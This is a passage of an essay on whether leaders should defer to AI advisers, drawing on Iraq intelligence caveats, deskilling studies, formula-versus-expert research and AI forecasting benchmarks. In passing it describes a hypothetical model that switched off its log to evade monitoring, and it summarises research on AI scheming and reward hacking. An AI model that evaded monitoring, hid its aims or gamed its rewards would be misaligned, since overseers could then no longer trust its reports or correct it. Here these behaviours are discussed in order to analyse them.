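The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets the two side by side. These are some of the differences:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
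| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Purpose of a new drone | Probably to deliver biological weapons, with a footnote in which the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed | "Most analysts assess" that it was probably for biological weapons, with no footnote |
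| Biological weapons | A list of ways in which Iraq could deliver them | The same list, plus "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The Committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also noted that the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on the disputed points. The Air Force, for instance, had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones.

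The public White Paper also left out a forecast that was important to anyone deciding whether to go to war. As the Carnegie Endowment describes it, the agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with these weapons, or to share them with al-Qaeda, unless he feared that his regime was about to fall. The agencies had low confidence in this forecast, but it implied that an invasion might provoke the attack that the invasion was supposed to prevent.

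Officials had ordinary explanations for some of the cuts. They told the Committee's staff that they had removed phrases like "we judge" because the paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* quotes the explanation that this was "purely for stylistic reasons". They said they had left out the names of dissenting agencies to avoid giving Iraq a plausible cover story. If these explanations are true, they are rather alarming, because they mean that sensible editing can make an estimate read as a fact without anyone intending to deceive.

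They may not be the whole truth. Prados reports in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the White Paper existed in July 2002, before senators had asked for the estimate. So the paper was not simply a shortened version of the estimate, and Prados thinks the drafts tend to support the charge that politics shaped the intelligence. But not every cut made Iraq sound more dangerous, since the White Paper also dropped a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons.

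The classified estimate opened with a list of key judgments, and a State Department analyst told the Committee that many readers read nothing else. One of those judgments stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst said that the fuller text behind it was more careful, and that the judgment should have begun with "we assess that". Shortening therefore removed doubts twice, first between the body of the estimate and its key judgments, and again between the estimate and the White Paper.

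But keeping every caveat would not have fixed the estimate. The Committee found that the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes that the classified version had plenty of caveats but still, in the Committee's view, failed to explain the uncertainty to policymakers properly. Several analysts said more time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions.

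The estimate was closer to an evidence-only paper than to a verdict because, like other US intelligence assessments, it did not recommend a policy. The Iraq case therefore shows what can happen when people shorten uncertain advice, whether or not it contains a recommendation. If an aide cut the minister's evidence page down to "The model switched off its log to evade monitoring", she would be no better off than with a bad verdict.

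A recommendation may be somewhat more vulnerable than a risk estimate to losing its caveats, because it still works as an instruction without them. "Ask the laboratory to wait" looks complete, while a leader who reads "There is a chance of a serious incident" at least has reason to ask how big the chance is. The obvious remedy is to compare the long and short versions before the leader reads the short one. Senate staff made that comparison more than a year after the war began. An AI system could now make a first attempt in minutes and list every "probably" missing from the short version.

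### What a leader learns by working it out

The learning argument concerns the minister's next decision as well as this one. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasts are often valuable for the process that produces them as well as the final number. A good scenario-planning exercise, for example, brings experts and decision makers together to think about possible futures in a structured way. Harford compares skipping that process to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay, the person who typed the prompt has missed the experience of thinking through the drafts.

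Harford also mentions research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford attributes this to the open mind that good forecasting requires. A minister who reads someone else's forecasts presumably gets less of this benefit.

This is also a problem for the evidence-only format, because an AI has already done all the forecasting on the minister's evidence page and she only has to weigh the results. If Harford is right about the process, she should sometimes make the forecasts herself, at least when she has an afternoon for it.

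Supporters of the learning argument also worry that skills fade when people rely on AI. Their best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

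Before, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and paid less attention without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients different. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill that the tool did not fully make up for,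 or something unrelated may have lowered detection in both groups. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

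| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that they learned from it or lost skill because of it.

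This doesn't quite contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI during the same weeks, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also used a different measure, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

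Doctors at one hospital in Japan alternated between working with and without AI for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues found no decline in what these doctors detected without AI, though the three years of added experience might have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. The colonoscopy evidence makes skill loss plausible but doesn't establish it.

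Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the tool might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that other differences between the patients were the more likely explanation. Nobody has settled this, but a leader taking AI advice might similarly attend to the risks the AI has put numbers on and overlook the ones it left out.

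### From polyps to strategy

Spotting a polyp is mostly perception. The doctor watches a screen for several minutes and has to notice something small. The minister has to decide what a strange test result means, what a laboratory will do and how much each outcome matters. A doctor's lapse in visual attention is weak evidence that the minister would get worse at these judgments.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes somewhat closer with an experiment on reading comprehension. In a final sample of 168 people, some worked through problems with an AI assistant while others had no help. The researchers then took the AI away. On the last three problems, the people who had used it solved 76% on average, against 89% for the control group, and they also skipped more problems. The result fits a loss of effort at least as well as a loss of skill, since people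 who have just had help may not feel like struggling. A tired minister might react the same way, but the experiment can't show what a year of AI advice would do to her judgment.

The minister gets less feedback than the doctors do, which partly weakens the learning argument. When doctors do thousands of colonoscopies, a laboratory can examine what they remove and a hospital can track their detection rates, but the minister rarely finds out whether she was right. People find it hard to build a skill without feedback, so she may have less skill at these decisions than she thinks, and less to lose by relying on an adviser. Making 80 such decisions a night would mostly give her practice at deciding quickly.

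However, if she does lose some ability, nobody will notice. The Polish researchers could detect a fall of 6 percentage points because they had a rate to measure. No department keeps a comparable figure for its minister's judgment.

The leader's best chance to learn is from the few forecasts whose outcomes become known. If she wrote down her own probabilities for those before reading the adviser's, she would find out within weeks how accurate hers were.

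## The case for deferring to an AI that judges better

Suppose the minister records her forecasts for a year and finds that the adviser's were better. People who favour deference think she should then follow the adviser. Psychologists debated much the same question about simple formulas decades before AI advisers existed.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners. For each prisoner, a sociologist named Burgess had counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would do well. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,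 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had found about 20 comparisons of formulas and experts for a book on the subject. The formula did at least as well in every one. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), examined studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average.

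Grove and Meehl count 64 of the 136 studies in that review as clear wins for the formula, 64 as rough ties, and 8, or 6%, as clear wins for the experts. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the one between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. Other ways of analysing the studies put the formulas' share of clear wins as low as 33%. The experts often had more information than the formula, and never less.

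*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the formulas' advantage as small but consistent. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The saving matters less to the minister, because her ten minutes are worth little compared with what depends on her decision.

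### Why a consistent rule beats an inconsistent judge

Experts may know which facts matter and still lose, because they give those facts the wrong weights, or weigh them differently from one case to the next. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that separates these problems:

> Accuracy = (knowledge × consistency × predictability) + extra insight

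Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the actual outcomes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Predictability is how well the available facts predict the outcome. Knowledge is how closely the expert's way of weighing the facts matches the best way, and consistency is how steadily the expert applies their own way. Extra insight is whatever the expert notices that a simple weighting of the facts would miss.

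Suppose a loan officer has a knowledge of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.8, in a field where predictability is 0.7. Without extra insight, the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. An equation fitted to the officer's past judgments has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The equation uses only what the officer already believed, but applies it the same way every time.

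The officer's extra insight could close the gap. In full, the term for that insight is C × √(1 − consistency²) × √(1 − predictability²), where C measures how well the part of the officer's judgment that the equation doesn't capture predicts the part of the outcome that the facts don't explain. Closing the gap would take a C of about 0.29, which is quite a lot.

Real gains are often smaller than in this example. Among the 35 studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, the gain in correlation from using an equation was 0.07 for managers predicting a magazine's advertising sales and 0.03 for bank officers predicting bankruptcies. For family doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, the equation did slightly worse than the doctors. Overall, the equations predicted better than people did, and their advantage was larger when the outcome was objective. There was no clear sign that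 expertise made a difference.

An AI adviser isn't automatically as consistent as a formula, as AlgorithmWatch's test with the two political offices showed. The minister's staff would have to check whether it is consistent.

### The broken leg

An expert may have information that a formula lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Everyone agrees that it is right to overrule the formula in this case.

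But Grove and Meehl think experts see "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding the formula, far too often. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and they generally aren't.

This argument is good but incomplete, as Grove and Meehl admit. Some disagreements are deliberate overrides, and others happen because the expert is inconsistent. The deliberate ones might be right more often than not, but the inconsistent ones could hide this by lowering the overall success rate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They provisionally advised overriding only for a fact that is nearly certain and has a nearly certain effect.

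For the minister, a broken leg might be a call from the testers at half past five saying that the log was producing errors in those six tasks and no others, but a feeling that the laboratory's chief executive sounded evasive would not qualify.

The formula research gives her a good reason to defer on familiar kinds of predictions for which many outcomes have been recorded. It doesn't show how much a safer release is worth, because a person had chosen the target for every formula studied.

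### Deference in AI safety

Burgess could check his count against 3,000 known outcomes, but some AI safety researchers want to defer to AI systems on questions that have no known outcomes to check against.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe: the system is incapable of causing one, safeguards would stop it, it reliably behaves as intended, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn to the argument from AI advisers last, when AI systems have become too complex for people to assess on their own.

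In the minister's case, the laboratory might tell her that several AI advisers had studied the log and agreed that the model was safe. She could treat this as evidence, as regulators already treat the opinions of human experts. The argument works only if the advisers give their honest best judgment and are at least as competent as the people who would otherwise decide.

Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses handing over much more than a minister does by adopting one recommendation about one model. Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions.

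Greenblatt thinks that refusing to defer will become steadily less competitive. He imagines a project with thousands of AI copies or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, a three-week delay would lose the equivalent of nearly three years' work per copy. People who insist on checking all of the work will delay it, and rivals who check less will overtake them.

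This is a good reason to expect people to defer, but it doesn't show that the AI's judgment is better. A leader might hand over decisions because everyone else has, and end up with worse decisions. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and would much prefer more time. The post suggests that a developer with no time left may have no better option, though it doesn't argue for this. A minister, unlike a developer in a race, may be able to slow the race down, and asking for three weeks is a small attempt to do so.

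### What the AI would have to be like

Greenblatt's first condition is that the AI isn't scheming, which means behaving well for now while hiding aims it would pursue given the chance. A power-seeking AI that understood its situation would give excellent advice in every trial, so tests of its judgment would show little until someone had ruled out scheming. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have solved this problem separately, which is a very large assumption.

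Greenblatt also recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because more capable systems are more likely to be scheming. If that is right, the most capable AI available may not be the best one for a leader to defer to.

An AI with no hidden aims could still do careless work, so the next condition is that it really tries to help, even on long and confusing tasks where nobody could tell if it didn't. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that score well, and Greenblatt notes that recent systems sometimes show behaviour like reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the job properly. A programmer may soon notice that the code doesn't work, but the minister would have no such warning if her adviser had learned that confident, tidy pages score well and wrote her one without properly considering why the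 log went off.

The AI also has to reason well where feedback is poor. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the level of the best human experts in AI safety. But those experts disagree about almost everything important. Greenblatt names four prominent ones whose views differ hugely, and thinks reasoning as good as theirs would probably be enough. Poor choices within the range of their views might make the work several times slower without ruining it.

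That could be true of a large research programme, which can try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. It is less reassuring for the minister, who has to choose just one option by six o'clock.

Companies may not develop this kind of judgment in their AIs without a special effort, because customers complain about bad code but seldom find out about bad advice on a question with no clear answer. Greenblatt also points out that an AI with good judgment might conclude that its own maker is being reckless, which gives the company a reason to train it not to be honest about this.

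The AI wouldn't have to meet these conditions perfectly. Greenblatt hopes that a good enough AI would improve its own reliability and then build more reliable successors, but admits that nobody knows exactly how this would work or how hard it would be to reach that point. Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at over 90% if they have a good start and a lead of about a month over rivals, though most of the difficulty is in getting that good start.

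### Deferring task by task

A leader can defer on some questions and not others. Greenblatt calls this partial deference and expects it to matter well before anyone defers completely. If an AI were reliable at everything except strategy, for example, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later system could take them over.

The minister's decision could be divided up like this:

| Question | Can anyone check the adviser's answer? | Who should judge |
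|---|---|---|
| Will the laboratory agree to wait? | Yes, soon after she asks | The adviser, if its record is better than hers |
| Will a rerun show the same behaviour? | Yes, after three weeks, if the testers do one | The adviser, if its record is better than hers |
| How much would waiting lower the risk? | Hardly ever | In dispute |
| How much is a lower risk worth? | No, because this depends on values | The minister |

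According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, several scholars have proposed a similar division of labour, in which people choose which facts to consider and a model combines them. When Denver chose its police bullets, officials also supplied the weights.

Even after full deference, Greenblatt wants people to keep the choices that depend most on values, such as how to govern the world in the long run. People would also keep the power to correct the AI. The AI would obey an agreed group of people, be honest with them, never manipulate them, and let them change its instructions or shut it down. This partly answers the legitimacy argument, because the AI would have no authority of its own.

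But many smaller value judgments come up during the work. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that is lobbying a government. Someone has to decide how persuasive the AI is allowed to be, and whether that changes if a rival AI, which it believes is scheming against humanity, is using far stronger persuasion. These decisions have to be made long before anyone settles the long-run future, and the minister might be the person the AI is lobbying.

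Greenblatt also considers letting people make the final strategic decisions with advice from AI, but doubts that this would allow a much lower standard for the AI. That seems right whenever the leader can't check the advice. If the minister decides for herself but accepts the 2% and 1% risk figures without checking them, a bad adviser can still lead her to a bad decision.

### Can anyone test strategic judgment?

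The case for deference depends on the AI judging better, and strategic judgment is the hardest ability to test. Clymer and colleagues write that an AI adviser's competence "should be easy to verify" by watching how it behaves, but they also say that deference is most useful when developers can't evaluate the task themselves. So the tasks on which people can verify an adviser's competence aren't the ones for which they most need it.

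In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber, a supporter of AI advice, imagines every government listening to trustworthy AI advisers. If runaway AI acceleration were dangerous, the advisers would all say so, and governments could coordinate because each would know that the others had heard the same warning. But Goldhaber grants that it may be too hard to check whether such advice is wise. If the advisers shared a flaw, governments could all receive the same bad advice and take the advisers' agreement as confirmation.

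Greenblatt expects testing to be hard too, and "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it. Testing would need a lot of human labour and good taste, and AI can't easily speed up that work until it is already fit to be deferred to. The post suggests several ways to address these problems.

One option is to leave strategy to people for now and accept the loss of speed. That is sensible, but for strategic questions it means giving up on deference until someone finds a better test.

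Developers could also test the AI in a field where people can check its work. For instance, they might remove a body of known string theory results from its training data and see whether it makes good progress by itself. This would expose an AI that can't do original research, but Greenblatt expects it to reveal less about whether the AI makes good strategic decisions. Past political decisions aren't much better as tests, because nobody tried the options that governments rejected.

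Forecasting is a more promising test, because it draws on many of the same abilities as strategy and people can check forecasts against what happens. In Greenblatt's demanding version, developers would take an AI that had never been trained on forecasting, give it huge resources, and ask it to forecast as well as it could. To do well, the AI would have to work out how to improve itself at the task and how to combine many sources of evidence. If it succeeded, the minister would have a reason to trust its probabilities, though she still couldn't check the ones for the option she rejected.

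The most ambitious proposal is to measure how an AI's behaviour changes as its work gets harder to check. Developers would train some versions with weak human supervision and others with better supervision, on shorter and longer tasks, and then grade them all as carefully as possible. If the weakly supervised versions behaved just as well, developers would have some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that no one can supervise. This addresses the right question, but Greenblatt doesn't expect clear results. Developers would also have to extrapolate beyond the tasks that anyone could grade.

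Clymer and colleagues suggest bridging the gap in small steps, with trusted AI systems helping to develop slightly stronger ones. Small steps help only if the errors don't add up. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving good judgment, ten steps would preserve it only about 60% of the time. Greenblatt hopes each AI would correct the mistakes of the one before it. But an AI needs good judgment to recognise a mistake in judgment, so the first AI would already need the ability that nobody knows how to test.

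Supporters of deference can also fairly reply that nobody has tested the minister's strategic judgment either. Grove and Meehl asked what, other than pride, entitled a clinician with no record of past predictions to claim to be better than a formula, and one could ask a minister the same question.

She has no good answer, but the adviser has no record either. People also know more about how humans go wrong: Greenblatt notes that trial periods work fairly well for judging human workers, and that people have much less experience of how AI systems can vary. A minister with poor judgment affects one country until someone replaces her, while a flawed adviser could mislead every government that uses it. For now, these differences favour deferring to a well-tested adviser on whether the laboratory will agree to wait, but not on how much safer the wait would make anyone.

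## Are AI advisers more accurate on the decisions leaders face?

There is now good evidence that AI can forecast events about as well as the best human forecasters. The evidence on how well AI predicts a policy's effects is much thinner, and nobody has a way to score overall verdicts on AI policy.

### Forecasting events

AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock heads, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test of forecasting accuracy.

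Its scores start from the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance is off by 0.2 if it happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is the average of these errors after squaring. ForecastBench also adjusts for how hard the questions were, and then converts the result:

> Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who calls everything 50-50 scores 50. Harford gave these scores in autumn 2026:

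| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Just over 61 |

Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. Harford points out that this is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

The minister is probably closer to the ordinary person than to the superforecaster, so a specialised system would probably beat her on questions like these. An ordinary chatbot, which most leaders seem to use, might not. Chatbots may soon catch up, though. For *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander interviewed people at the Institute, and he thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

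The top system on ForecastBench came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and the Institute describes parity only as likely.

The main objection is that the human scores are old. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The Institute admits the adjustment linking the two grows less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest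 in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids most of this problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points a question. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is:

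> 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A gap of 0.26 points is like the professionals giving a 60% probability to an event that happens while the bots give it 59.8%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like giving 60% when the bots give 49%.

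Accuracy still depends on which bot is used. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

Metaculus reports that in the spring round the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The questions resolved within a few months and covered subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The minister's question about whether the laboratory will agree to wait is similar in form, but much of the relevant information is inside the laboratory, where neither bots nor professionals can search for it.

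### When there is no market price to copy

ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction platforms, where people trade on or forecast public events. It shows every forecaster the platform's current price or probability, which is usually a good forecast, so a system could do well by copying it.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93 on these questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

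ForecastBench also tests some plain models both with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than forecasting 50% on every question, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

The superforecasters also saw the market price, so this is no reason to prefer human forecasters. But there is no market price for whether the laboratory will agree to the minister's request. The plain models lacked a specialised system's search tools, so 51.5 is probably too pessimistic for a good adviser. Still, the result suggests that she should look for an adviser's record on questions that had no market price to copy.

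Good Judgment describes a related test by the Financial Times, in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanation of one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such a system is useful mainly to people who haven't already checked the market.

It also matters whether an adviser sees other people's forecasts before making its own. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared forecasts that language models made from the question alone with forecasts they made after seeing an outside probability, on 4,974 questions. The models' own forecasts were more accurate when they had seen the outside probability. But combining their forecasts with that probability then brought 53% less improvement, presumably because the models had moved towards the number they were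 shown. If the minister's officials think there is an 80% chance that the laboratory will agree, she should get the AI's forecast before telling it theirs.

### What would happen if she acted

The minister mainly wants to know what would change if she asked for a delay. She may not learn this from a conditional forecast, even an accurate one.

Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027. That wouldn't show that a Democratic victory harms the economy. Statisticians write the two questions differently:

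P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen.

The first is an ordinary conditional forecast and the second is a causal one. On the minister's evidence page, the chance of a serious incident was 2% if the model goes out tomorrow and 1% if the laboratory waits. Suppose that the risk is 1% at careful laboratories and 2% at careless ones, whether or not they wait, and that only the careful ones agree to wait. If the adviser doesn't know which kind of laboratory this is, both figures are correct as conditional forecasts, even though waiting doesn't lower the risk at either kind.

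The opposite mistake is also possible. Laboratories might agree to wait mainly when they privately suspect a fault. Waiting could then cut their risk from 4% to 2% and still appear useless, because laboratories that had no such fault and didn't wait would also have a 2% risk.

Companies already sell both conditional and causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one function for how the world might turn out and another for choices they control. An AI can also try to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by holding fixed everything else that might explain the result. Ten yes-or-no background facts have 1,024 combinations, which would be an impractical amount of work for a person but would add only somewhat to the cost of using an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but no studies of how well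 it works.

Even on ordinary conditional forecasts, AI systems have a weaker record than on forecasts of events. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, as if they hadn't quite understood the concept. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person.

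### Replaying a simulated world

Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Institute therefore uses simulated worlds, including Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which players build rival empires. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward again. In an early version of this test, Lee, Merrill and Karger (*ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026) gave one civilisation 500 extra gold, or changed its government to a republic, and scored the models' forecasts against what followed.

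Alexander described the Freeciv work in November as an experiment in progress. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of results the same month, in a paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tested 24 models on eight Freeciv games, each played to turn 60 and then continued 1,000 times. If a civilisation captured a rival's city in 300 of the continuations, the true probability was 30%. This removes most of the luck from scoring, because a forecast of 30% is right whatever happens in any single game.

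The models read a report on each game and made forecasts. Then they received one true fact about what happened later and forecast again. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the change wrong, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

No model beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used only how often the same kind of event had happened in the other games. The average model's errors were equivalent to being off by about 34 percentage points, compared with 25 for the baseline. This comparison is a bit harsh on the models, because the baseline drew on other games that they never saw. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting that each model allowed, so the best systems would probably do better at their highest settings.

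Those Freeciv questions tested ordinary conditional forecasts. To test causal forecasts, the researchers simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and asked how many would become infected if 25%, 50% or 90% received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models generally did better. This is evidence that AI can predict the effect of an intervention.

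After adjusting for scale, the models' average error was about three times as large when 25% of people were vaccinated as when 90% were. One plausible reason is that vaccinating nearly everyone stops most infections, while with a quarter vaccinated the forecaster must judge how much a partial measure helps. A three-week delay is also a partial measure. Standard equations describe how an epidemic spreads, and they beat 17 of the 24 models when there was no vaccine, but no such equations exist for what a laboratory does with three extra weeks.

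The minister's forecasts are also about an unlikely event, and the researchers tested forecasts of unlikely events in a city-building game with random disasters. For events whose true probability averaged 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions, since an unsure forecaster tends to guess too high when an event is in fact very rare. But the minister's case for a delay depends on the difference between 2% and 1%, and errors this large could easily obscure it.

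The models could also underestimate the chance of high outcomes. In Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, the true figure was about 56% of the time above a level that the models had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Lee and colleagues found the same fault outside the game, in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States, where the true figure was above that level 82% of the time at 20 weeks.

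The wording of a question can also skew an AI adviser's answer. *Unstable Intelligence*, a paper in Rutgers Business Review, tested whether ChatGPT could tell if research hypotheses had turned out to be true. In 2025 it was right about only 16.4% of the false ones, because it leaned strongly towards answering yes. A minister who asks whether a delay would make people safer should also ask, in a separate chat, why it might make no difference.

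### Forecasting AI itself

Decisions about AI safety depend partly on how quickly AI will improve. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. That November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

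A single miss doesn't prove much, since events given a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty. But when one does happen, it multiplies by ten the odds that a forecaster who said 50% had the better estimate than one who said 5%.

Most of the other wrong forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had also expected slower progress, suggests that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

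Even the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with the best human forecasters. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. It announced parity in July 2026, well within that range.

Assuming that progress will be faster than the forecasts imply can also lead to errors. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later revised this figure to about 75%.

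A good record of predicting AI benchmarks is also a weak reason to trust an adviser on how a government or a laboratory will react. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by predicting technical progress, while politics and economics now increasingly determine what happens. Their political forecasts have been less successful.

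The public made the same mistake, so this is no reason to prefer the minister's own forecast to the adviser's. If the adviser underestimates how capable the new model is, it may also underestimate the risk of releasing it. But it may underestimate how much ground the laboratory would lose in three weeks too, so it isn't obvious which way its recommendation should change. A careful adviser could at least rerun its calculation assuming faster progress and tell the minister whether the recommendation changes.

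### How many decisions it would take

Even if we could know for certain whether each verdict was right, it would take a great many verdicts to show that one adviser was better than another.

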